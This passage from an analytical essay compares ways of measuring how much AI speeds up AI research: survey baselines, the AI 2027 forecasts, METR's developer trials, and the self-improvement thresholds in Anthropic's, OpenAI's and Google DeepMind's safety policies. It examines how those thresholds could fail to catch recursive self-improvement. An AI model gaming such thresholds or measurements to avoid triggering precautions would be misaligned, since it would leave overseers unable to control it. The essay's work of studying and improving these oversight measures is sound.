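| Respondents meant progress, as the form asked | 1.20x | 1.14x |

The bottom row requires 2023 models to have made research 14% faster than 2022 models did, which contradicts Lifland's low opinion of them. The top row closes nearly the whole gap without relying on the baseline year, but it requires every respondent to have made the same mistake. If only two of the five did, correcting their answers with the 0.34 exponent leaves the median between about 1.08x and 1.2x, depending on which two. The survey alone therefore does not lead to 1.05x, so part of the difference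 must have come from the team's own judgement.

Lifland and the reader also disagreed about how to describe the gap. The reader called it a 75% reduction, because a gain of 20% had become a gain of 5%. Lifland said that the right comparison was the exponent *n* for which 1.05^*n* = 1.2. This is about 3.7, so 1.05 is about 1.2 raised to the power 0.27. His method suits a model in which progress is a product of labour and compute, each raised to a power, because the conversion from labour to progress is then also a power. For small speedups the two methods give nearly the same result, since both shrink the gain to about a quarter. But if labour became 10 times as fast, cutting the gain by 75% would give 3.25x, while the exponent would give about 1.9x.

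The reader accepted the exponent for people who had made no allowance for compute, but not for those who had. If someone has already reduced an estimate from labour to progress, a forecaster who then applies the full conversion counts the compute bottleneck twice. The reader also worried that a correction made after seeing the answers could hide a real signal, and asked whether a different question would need no correction. Lifland said he would adjust less if respondents had to explain how they got from labour to progress, and if the team counted only those who showed they understood the step.

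This bears on the reader's claim that progress was seven months ahead of the forecast. Converting 1.33x from the survey's baseline year to the panel's gives about 1.27x, which the panel's forecast reaches in the autumn of 2025, so the mismatch in years explains only a few months of the lead. But if 1.33x is a labour figure, applying the 0.34 exponent gives 1.10x, which is below the panel's value for April. The quantity the respondents had in mind therefore mattered much more than the baseline year in determining whether progress was ahead of the forecast or behind it.

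Lifland predicted that people outside the frontier companies would report higher speedups than people inside, because their work depends less on compute and more often starts from scratch. A year later, the median reported speedup was about 4x among Anthropic's research staff and between 1.4x and 3x in METR's wider survey, depending on the question. This is the opposite of the order he predicted, but it is weak evidence against him because Anthropic's staff had a stronger model and both surveys asked about people's own output, not about a company's progress.

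### Do the reasons hold?

Lifland's argument about memory is based on how long ago each baseline was. In early 2025, the end of 2023 was a little over a year back, and work with no AI was further back for anyone who had adopted early tools. But to use the AI of 2023 as a baseline, a person has to remember both how she worked then and how much the tools helped. Memories of the tools are likely to be poor, because models changed every few months, while many researchers have years of experience of working without AI. METR's respondents in early 2026 had been programming with AI for 19 months on average, so the average respondent started in about the summer of 2024. A question about the AI of late 2023 would have asked many of them about tools they had never used.

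If the AI of 2023 gave researchers almost no help, imagining work with it is much the same as imagining work with no AI, so using the recent date makes the question no easier. If it did give real help, the choice of date matters, but respondents have to remember how much it helped. The argument that respondents can remember working with recent AI is strongest for people who began their careers with AI and have never worked without it.

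Surveying people also works better for a lagged baseline than for a fixed one. If a survey always asks about the AI of twelve months ago, respondents look back the same distance every year. METR's 2026 survey, for example, asked about March 2025. A fixed baseline such as the end of 2023 will be six years in the past by 2030, and people will remember it no better than they now remember working without AI.

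The argument about forecasting is stronger, but it favours a baseline fixed at a recent date over one that lags by a set period, though a lag is better for asking people about the present. A researcher might be asked in April 2025 how fast algorithmic progress will be in January 2027. If the baseline is the AI of April 2025, she knows it from daily work and has to imagine only the AI of January 2027. If the baseline is a world without AI, she has to imagine both. A twelve-month lag is worse still, because she would compare the AI of January 2027 with the AI of January 2026, and neither exists yet. *AI 2027* got only part of the benefit of a fixed date, because its panel's baseline was already 16 months old when the scenario appeared.

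This convenience makes the forecast harder to check. Someone checking it in January 2027 would have to remember, or reconstruct, what the AI of April 2025 did for her. Forecasters can make this easier by writing down, when they make the forecast, how much they estimate current AI speeds up research compared with no AI. Later readers can then convert between the two baselines.

The modelling argument rests on Lifland and Jurkovic's calculation. They estimate how many months of work, at the 2024 pace of progress, separate present AI from AI that automates coding. That pace includes whatever help researchers got from the AI of 2024, so a multiplier over the AI of 2024 starts at 1x, and they can divide the months by it directly. With a multiplier over no AI, they would first have to estimate how much AI helped in 2024 and divide that out.

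This baseline saves one division, but only if the multiplier and the unit of work refer to the same year, which they did not always do in *AI 2027*. The baseline also can't be the present day. In the method intended for *AI 2027*, the multiplier's excess over 1 grows exponentially from its starting value, for example from 0.1 to 7.5, and an excess of exactly zero cannot grow that way. "A bit nicer" seems about right as a description of the baseline's convenience, though whether the choice changes a model's forecast is a separate question.

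### How readers took the figures

The reader was right to predict misreading, partly because the scenario encouraged it. Its text explains the 1.5x multiplier as making as much progress in one week with AI as in 1.5 weeks "without AI usage", which is a no-AI baseline. The summary table in *Takeoff Forecast* also compares AI with "humans-only". Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a detailed commentary on the scenario, describes AI research at the end of the story as running 2,500 times faster than it would have "without AI assistance". This follows from a careful reading of the scenario. Lifland used the same baseline in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, where he explained the 1.5x as a comparison with "if it were just humans".

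This does more harm when the speedup is small. Suppose that the AI of 2023 made algorithmic progress 5% faster than no AI. The 2,500x then becomes about 2,600x over no AI, which would change nobody's view of the scenario, and the 1.5x becomes a little under 1.6x. But the 1.05x for December 2024 becomes 1.10x, which doubles the gain from AI. Small speedups are also the ones people can check against their own experience, as the LessWrong reader was trying to do. Lifland may have been right that few people were confused in a way that mattered for the story as a whole, but anyone testing its early forecasts against surveys needed to know the baseline year.

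Disagreements of this size have affected forecasts. The AI Futures Project replaced its models in December 2025, and its *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier models did, in significant part because it predicts smaller speedups in the years before that. The post also notes that many researchers claim AI is already speeding up their work, but that the true extent is unclear.

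### How a dated baseline ages

For a given kind of work, the speedup that the AI of a fixed date gives over no AI is constant, so a forecaster needs to estimate it only once. If the AI of 2023 gives a speedup of between 1x and 1.1x, then a 5x speedup over the AI of 2023 is a speedup of between 5x and 5.5x over no AI, whether someone measures it in 2026 or 2030. The factor changes if the work changes, since old models may be useless for tasks that people have only recently taken on.

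"The AI of 2023" could mean the models on public sale or the ones in use inside the leading companies, which are usually ahead. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the gap will be between about a week and six months by the time AI automates coding. Researchers at those companies, whose answers the *AI 2027* team most wanted, might therefore disagree with everyone else about whether a model came before the cut-off. It is also unclear whether the baseline includes only the coding programs of the time or also the ones people now use with older models, since nobody in 2023 could run a 2023 model inside a 2026 coding agent.

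Over a few years, estimators are likely to move the date. The survey's cut-off was the end of 2022 until the LessWrong reader switched it to 2023 with Lifland's approval, so answers from before and after the change would not be directly comparable. Each move is reasonable, since the newer date is easier to remember, but after several moves the baseline is no longer fixed and shifts irregularly. The error from an unannounced move also grows as AI becomes more useful. On the assumptions in the table above, moving the cut-off from the end of 2022 to the end of 2023 lowers every figure by about 5%, and moving it from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025 lowers them by about 19%. On the faster path that follows from Kokotajlo's 2026 estimates for coding, where a 2x speedup over no AI is 1.7x over the AI of a year earlier, a one-year move to the present would lower them by about 40%. Readers can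 correct for such a change if a figure comes with the names of the models in its baseline and their estimated speedup over no AI.

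## Comparing with the pace of a past period

A historical-rate baseline lets an estimator compare present progress with actual past progress, without having to imagine working with worse tools or none. AI companies released their models on known dates, analysts have estimated how much computing power went into many of them, and benchmark scores show roughly how good they were.

Using a past period also gives a safety policy a fixed threshold. If a company promises stronger precautions once progress reaches twice its 2018–2024 pace, better AI tools bring the company closer to that threshold without changing it. A limit measured against the AI of twelve months earlier may never take effect, as happened with the 6x limit on the stylised path in the first section. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all used a past pace in their policies on AI R&D.

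### Measuring the past pace

To ask forecasters about a 3x acceleration, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute needed a measure of past progress. They used effective compute, and asked how likely it was to grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

When METR compares two models by effective compute, it allows about three months to adapt the older algorithms to the larger scale. If the newer model used twice the compute and its algorithms needed half as much compute to reach the same performance, effective compute grew 4x.

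It is hard to say when two very different models have "the same performance". Researchers have often used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but METR rejected it because it misses gains from the later stages of training, which produced reasoning models. METR instead imagined a panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value from benchmarks and other tests. The panel is theoretical, so someone still has to estimate the past pace from the dates, chips and scores.

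The choice of years also matters. In its introduction, METR describes the same acceleration as three years of recent progress, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, happening every year. That period runs from 2022 to 2025, not 2018 to 2024, and Forethought uses 2020 to 2024. If progress was faster in the later years, tripling their pace is harder than tripling the 2018–2024 pace. METR found signs that participants had understood the question differently.

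The eight experts on AI forecasting gave a 3x acceleration a median chance of 20%, and the ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, gave it 8%. The question counted acceleration from any cause, but both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to grow much faster and improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to accelerate. When METR asked them to suppose that AI had done better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Because the pilot was so small, METR treats its results as only suggestive.

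### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for dramatic acceleration several times. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined the threshold as effective compute growing as much in one year as it would have in two years at the average pace of early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic roughly estimated that average at 35x a year. Effective compute grows by multiplication, so doubling the pace meant growth of 35 × 35, or about 1,000x, in a year, rather than 70x. On the same estimate, METR's 3x acceleration would need about 43,000x a year.

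Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), from February, described the threshold more loosely, as AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers found this wording unclear, and Anthropic revised it in April. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) refers to double the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities". Anthropic explains that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

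Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which compute grows 3x and algorithms become 3x as efficient, so effective compute grows 9x. At double that pace, it would grow 81x in a year. The 9x is only an example, but the measured speedup depends heavily on the estimate of past growth. A company that reached 81x in a year would be moving twice as fast as a 9x baseline, but only about 1.2 times as fast as a baseline of 35x, the figure given earlier.

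In the April revision, Anthropic also stopped using past years as the baseline and instead compared progress with the rate it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D", which is a no-AI baseline applied to overall progress. Anthropic called the revisions mostly clarifications but acknowledged some changes of substance to the threshold.

In July Anthropic added a past pace again. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a dramatic acceleration has occurred if all of these hold:

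- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions.
- That progress is also twice as fast as the fastest extended progress Anthropic has observed without such contributions, over at least three model generations.
- Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general gains in productivity.
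- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Anthropic made the change because people had asked about a case that the April wording left open, in which overall progress is constant or slowing but still dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI. Anthropic decided that this case would not cross the threshold, arguing that if other factors keep offsetting AI's help, progress may well continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the work of making still better AI. Anthropic admits that this has been hard to define in a testable way.

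The policy also has a test that doesn't depend on a past pace. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the report's argument had missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before that point.

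### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement, and both refer to 2024. A model reaches the High level if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security controls.

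The Critical level is fully automated AI R&D. OpenAI accepts either of two signs of it, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace must last for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter time, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. At the Critical level, OpenAI commits to stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

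The "2024 baseline" in OpenAI's High level could mean what its researchers produced in 2024 (a historical-rate baseline) or what they would produce now with 2024 tools (a recent-AI baseline). Neither is a no-AI baseline, because the researchers already had ChatGPT in 2024. People hired since 2024 also have no earlier year at the company to compare with. Under either reading, the level is far below Anthropic's doubling, because one assistant per researcher would at most double the amount of labour, which with Kwa's exponent speeds up R&D by no more than about 1.5x.

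OpenAI may replace these definitions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still assessed Astra under the existing framework and linked to the framework's 2025 update.

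Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework also used a past pace as its baseline, but gave no dates. One of its levels covered models that people could use, or had used, to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Anyone applying this test must choose the historical period and decide how large a speedup counts as substantial.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post from May 2026, argues that the Critical level's requirement of a 5x acceleration sustained for several months would let about three years of progress accumulate before OpenAI had to stop. The author points out that Anthropic's threshold is 2x. The author also objects that OpenAI judges its own compliance, since self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators. The final objection is that OpenAI has not defined "generational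 improvement" or "several months", so nobody can measure whether it has reached the level.

The objection about measurement is the strongest. Even the three-year estimate depends on how many months are measured, because a 5x pace yields about three years of 2024 progress after seven months but only 15 months' worth after three. The comparison with Anthropic leaves out what each company promises to do. OpenAI has committed to halt development at its threshold, while Anthropic has committed to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. A company could reasonably set a later trigger for a harsher response, but a halt after three years of progress may come too late to help. OpenAI could also reach the Critical level earlier through the research-scientist agent, but the framework includes no way to measure that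 either.

As an alternative, the author proposes halting when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, as evaluated by an independent body. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long skilled people take to do it. This threshold depends on capability rather than pace, so nobody would need to estimate the progress made in 2024. But it assumes that AI that can do long tasks will greatly speed up research. The experts in METR's pilot were less sure of this, since their forecasts hardly changed when they supposed that AI could outdo people on month-long projects.

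In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that AI developers share a series of capability thresholds, and that a developer should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI considers perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for these thresholds. METR's reason for rejecting perplexity applies here too, so the other evaluations are important.

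### How much of an acceleration AI causes

The pace of progress in a past period partly reflects how fast chips, staff and spending were growing then, and that growth may be faster or slower in future. METR noted in 2025 that maintaining the current rate of progress already took a potentially unsustainable pace of investment. If spending slows, progress could fall below its old pace even if AI is helping researchers more than ever.

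This is why it matters whether a policy counts only acceleration that AI causes. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each used to triple effective compute every year, for a total gain of 9x. If each tripling is one step, the past pace was two steps a year. The table shows three ways the present could differ.

| What has changed | Steps from compute | Steps from algorithms, without AI's help | Steps from algorithms, with AI's help | Present pace over past pace | Present pace over no AI |
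|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI's help | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2x | 2x |
| More chips and staff, some help from AI | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2x | 1.14x |
| Fewer new chips, harder problems, much help from AI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1x | 2x |

In the middle case progress doubles, from two steps a year to four, but AI adds only half a step. Without AI the company would have made 3.5 steps, so AI accounts for a quarter of the acceleration and the progress multiplier is 4 ÷ 3.5, or 1.14x. Anthropic's 2025 test on effective compute would have counted this as a doubling. In the last case AI doubles the rate of progress, but a test against the past pace detects no acceleration.

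Anthropic's April wording, with its no-AI baseline, would cover the last case and leave out the middle one. The July wording leaves out both cases, because it requires progress to be twice as fast on both comparisons. This makes false alarms from a burst of chip purchases less likely. But a company could also come to depend on AI for half of its progress without crossing the threshold, and could speed up sharply if the supply of chips recovered.

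However, to fill in the columns that exclude AI's help, a company has to judge what its researchers would have achieved without AI, the same problem that made a past pace attractive as a baseline. Anthropic's policy requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be "plausible". This low standard of proof is sensible if waiting for certainty would defeat the purpose of the threshold.

### Anthropic's pace in autumn 2026

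Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose quickly in 2026. In April it put the figure well short of 2x. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic gave at least 1.5x in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x in the card for a Haiku model. Mowshowitz does not repeat the baselines for these two figures, but he compares both directly with an outside estimate from November.

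METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of that estimate. METR investigated for 11 weeks with access to internal data and staff, and measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. It found that scores had grown 1.9x as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

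Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the earlier period as the previous twelve months, whereas Mowshowitz gives March 2024 to October 2025. Researchers already had AI assistance in either period, so 1.9x understates the speedup relative to the pace without AI. If AI was already speeding up progress by 5% in those months, the same result would be about 2x the pace without AI at the time.

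The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz notes that, on public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump, with no lasting change of pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7x to about 1.9x. Companies finish models before they release them, so comparing today's unreleased models with only public ones from the past would exaggerate the acceleration. However, METR's data did include one unreleased model from 2022.

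Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Whether it has depends partly on what Anthropic means by the rate it would "expect" without significant AI contributions.

Cotra's conclusion is reasonable if that rate is simply the old trend, because 1.9x is too close to 2x to distinguish with this measurement, and Anthropic needs only to expect a doubling, not to have observed one. The case is weaker if the rate means today's progress with AI's help removed. If AI caused 60% of the extra progress, the pace without AI would be 1.36x the old one, and the progress multiplier would be 1.9 ÷ 1.36, or 1.4x. If AI caused 90%, the multiplier would be about 1.7x. These are averages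 for the year, and METR found that AI's share was growing, so the multiplier by October was probably higher.

Anthropic's wording supports reading the baseline as either a past period or today's progress without AI. Anthropic asks separately whether staff or compute caused the doubling, which would be unnecessary if the comparison already accounted for them. But its explanation of the July change describes progress that is faster "than it would be in the absence of advanced AI tools", which is a comparison with today's progress without AI.

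A doubling on an index of benchmarks may also differ from a doubling in the policy's sense. Anthropic illustrates its threshold with effective compute, while METR measured points on a scale. The two measures agree only if every tripling of effective compute adds the same number of points.

Cotra also works out what a doubling implies about researchers. If training compute grows no faster than before, all the extra progress must come from algorithms. If compute and algorithms each supplied half of past progress, algorithms must advance three times as fast to double the overall pace, as in the first row of the table. If algorithms supplied two thirds, they must advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses 2x to 3x to allow for some uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

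Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments contribute equally to improving algorithms, so the speedup in labour has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or roughly 4x to 9x. She then raises this to a serial uplift of about 10x, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner and researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace.

The estimate fits what Anthropic's staff reported to METR. Users of the most capable internal model said, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The agreement is weak support, because that figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and METR has long warned that people overstate such gains. Cotra also calls her 10x estimate very uncertain. But she calculated it from measured progress, so it provides a check on the surveys that doesn't depend on anyone's memory of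 work without AI.

Readers outside Anthropic can check much less of the attribution to AI. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that details of what drives the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He also promised a report from Anthropic on where it stands against its own policy.

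## Whether work without AI can still be observed

Measuring how much of a company's progress is due to AI requires knowing what its staff would have achieved without it. People who answer surveys have to guess. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign each of a person's tasks to be done with or without AI, then compare the times. This measures the speedup over no AI without relying on anyone's memory. But trials need people who are willing to do some of their work without AI, and METR (2026) reported in February that fewer people are. It called the data from its latest trial an unreliable signal of AI's current effect on developers.

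### METR's two trials

For the earlier trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed work the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, split into tasks of up to two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. Because they listed the tasks before the flip, its outcome could not influence which ones they chose.

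On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use any generative AI, including code completion by language models, but they could still use search engines that run AI in the background. The baseline was therefore very close to no AI. Developers mostly followed the rules, and the researchers found three cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings.

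Developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but over 246 tasks they took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers expected too much of AI and probably overused it. They already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, and AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that the developers relied on. AI's output was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Most of these conditions are weaker in new or unfamiliar code, where Becker and colleagues think AI could help a great deal. The result is strong evidence about maintaining old software and weaker evidence about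 research code, much of which is new.

METR began the second trial in August 2025. It had 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers came from the first trial, and the other 47 worked on a wider range of projects, some small or new.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
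| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

Both intervals from late 2025 include zero, so on the raw data AI may have made no difference. Dividing the returning developers' 1.22x by the earlier 0.84x gives an apparent speedup of about 1.45x over the AI of early 2025, but the 0.84x covers all 16 original developers and the 1.22x only the ten who took part again. METR thinks AI probably did help developers more by early 2026, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much more.

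### How refusals and withheld tasks lower the result

A developer who joins such a trial agrees to do about half of her submitted tasks without AI. A developer who thinks AI makes her five times as fast expects far more slow work than one who thinks it barely helps, so she is more likely to refuse. The people who join therefore tend to expect less from AI, and they probably gain less from it too. After METR's first trial, one developer told the researchers that he was unlikely to take part again for this reason. By the second trial, METR found it noticeably harder to recruit and keep developers.

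Developers who joined the study could still choose which tasks to submit, and between 30% and 50% of them said they had left some out because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving out a single large task can hide most of the speedup. Suppose a developer has ten ordinary tasks that take two hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and one large task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All eleven would take 40 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a speedup of 2x. If she keeps the large task out of the trial, the researchers compare 20 hours with 18 and get 1.1x. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the ten tasks in the trial, but adding more tasks like them would only make the 1.1x estimate more precise, without bringing it closer to 2x.

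The trial also lost information after it randomly assigned tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the tasks that go slowly by hand, the ones they complete make unassisted work look faster than it is. Some developers also said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. If they wrote more with AI, the trial measured the extra time but not the extra work, which made AI look less helpful than it was.

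METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The pay compensates developers for working without AI, so a lower rate is likely to drive away those who benefit most from it. METR believes that rising expectations of AI mattered more than the cut, but the two changed together and the data cannot separate their effects. The cut also makes the early and late groups differ for a reason unrelated to AI, so the change between them is harder to interpret as progress in AI.

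Restoring the pay would help for a while, but METR notes in the write-up of its 2026 survey that trials may become increasingly expensive because the extra effort of working without AI keeps growing. At $150 an hour, a task that takes a developer one hour with AI costs $150. Without AI, the same task costs $300 if AI doubles her speed and $750 if AI makes her five times as fast.

METR thinks its late-2025 figures are likely a lower bound, and notes that the error is limited because refusals and withheld tasks involve a minority of developers and tasks. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate this error using the data that METR released. AI saved 6% of the time across the whole sample. It saved 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

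That difference matters because people withhold tasks according to what they expect, and the first trial showed how wrong their expectations can be. Withholding tasks biases the estimate only if expectations are related to real gains, and TFD's split suggests that they are, at least somewhat. To roughly account for the missing data, TFD assumed that half of the developers and tasks had dropped out and that these would have shown gains near the top of the observed range. This raises the estimated time saving to about 20%, or a speedup of 1.25x.

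TFD deliberately made choices that lead to high estimates, but warns that nobody can really correct for observations that were never collected. The 1.25x estimate could still be too low because it extrapolates from tasks that developers were willing to do by hand, and few of those can resemble a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without.

### METR's redesigns

In the same February post, METR lists six ways to carry on measuring:

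- Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people accept the conditions.
- Observational data, such as the share of public code that AI agents write (about 4% of commits on GitHub came from Claude Code at the time) or transcripts of people working with them.
- Questionnaires with carefully chosen questions, alongside studies of how people spend their time.
- Experiments on fixed tasks, which the researchers choose instead of the developers.
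- Evaluations of how well AI agents do tasks on their own.
- Experiments that assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing.

Giving developers fixed tasks would stop them from withholding the ones where AI helps most, but the work would be less realistic. Becker and colleagues had criticised earlier experiments as unrealistic. In one, participants wrote a very basic web server 56% faster with AI, but that job is unlike most software work and was probably common in the models' training data. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout would also prevent withholding, but METR expects more people to refuse to take part, since half of them would lose AI completely. This design would also need more participants to detect the same effect.

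Three of the proposals include a control group that works without AI, and the other three have no control group. None has the control group use an older AI, though this would be much less demanding for participants.

### An older AI for the control group

Researchers have compared generations of AI in this way, mostly on short tasks outside software. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks that took 26 minutes on average. Each person was randomly assigned to one of 13 language models or to a group with no AI. Across all models, AI raised base earnings per minute by 81%, and because the pay per task was fixed, this is essentially a speedup of 1.8x over no AI. The speedup over the AI of a year earlier was much smaller, at roughly 1.09x, because each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%.

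The 8% may overstate the gain from a newer model alone, because it includes some of the gain from having any AI at all. Merali dated each model by the months since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and gave the group without AI a date of zero, as if it had used a model from that month.

The quality of the models' own work improved steadily with more training compute, and the best model scored above 6 out of 7. People who used the models scored about 4.35 whichever one they had, so those with the strongest models handed in worse work than the models produced alone. A trial of this kind measures what people get out of a model, which may improve much more slowly than the model itself.

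*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found, in an experiment with 300 professional translators, that a tenfold increase in a model's training compute made them 12.3% faster. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators, so the figures may depend on who takes part, and researchers at AI companies would be at the more skilled end of that range. The figures also may not hold for coding agents, because the participants used text chatbots with little access to other tools.

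The closest example for coding compares two types of AI assistant. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues recruited 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions, but had never used a coding agent. Each student worked for 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs code by itself. With Copilot, 25% of the students solved their task, compared with 60% with the agent.

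For correct solutions, the students spent 25.1 minutes of their own time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent, or 27.9 minutes including the time when the agent worked alone. The agent's speedup over Copilot is therefore 2x if only the students' own time counts and 0.9x if the agent's time alone is included. The first figure is right if people do other work while they wait, and the second if they sit and watch. METR's second trial had the same difficulty, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and could not easily say how long each task had taken.

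The experiment measured the effect of wrapping a model in a more independent program, for people new to that program. It provides little evidence about the effect of better models, because Chen and colleagues let participants use similarly capable models in both halves.

Observational work on public code repositories agrees with Merali's two figures. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) follows projects that adopted coding agents, and separates those that had already used AI code editors from those that had not. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) summarises such a comparison as finding large gains in development speed over no AI, where agents were the first AI tool, and minimal gains over the previous generation of tools, where AI editors came first. But projects choose when to adopt a tool, so the two kinds of project may differ in other ways, and development can speed up without any gain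 in value.

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which experienced developers or AI researchers do some of their own tasks with a current assistant and the rest with an older one. Recruiting for such a trial would be easier than for one that forbids AI on some tasks. A developer whose task would take 20 hours without AI might need four hours with last year's AI and two with this year's, so by submitting it she would risk losing two hours instead of 18. Researchers could also hide which model a participant has, at least until the participant can tell from its behaviour. In METR's trials participants always knew whether they had AI, and some in the first trial said that taking part had led them to overuse it.

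The trial would measure a speedup over lagged AI, not the total effect of AI, but researchers could estimate the total effect by combining the result with an earlier measurement, without asking anyone to work without AI again. METR's first trial measured a speedup of 0.84x for the AI of early 2025 over no AI. If similar developers on similar tasks now worked twice as fast with current AI as with the AI of early 2025, their speedup over no AI would be 2 × 0.84, or about 1.7x. Applying the interval from METR's trial gives a range of 1.4x to 2.0x.

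A trial comparing a new model with an older one requires the older model to be available and developers to work under the same conditions as when it was current. AI companies retire their models, and developers used to handing over whole tasks may use an older model badly, which would exaggerate the gain from the new one. Both groups would also have to be free to use no AI, as METR's developers were.

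Smaller differences are also harder to detect. In METR's second trial, the confidence interval for the new developers extended about 12 percentage points either side of the estimate. A trial that imprecise could not reliably detect a time saving of 8% a year, but it would clearly detect the 1.5x a year implied by METR's survey, which is a saving of a third. If models improve fast enough, people will refuse to work with even year-old AI. Researchers would then have to use a baseline less than a year old and run trials more often.

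### When AI changes the tasks themselves

Even if nobody refused to take part in a trial, it would still be unclear which tasks to time. With AI, people take on work they would never have done by hand, and under METR's distinction between old and new tasks, the same person has two different speedups.

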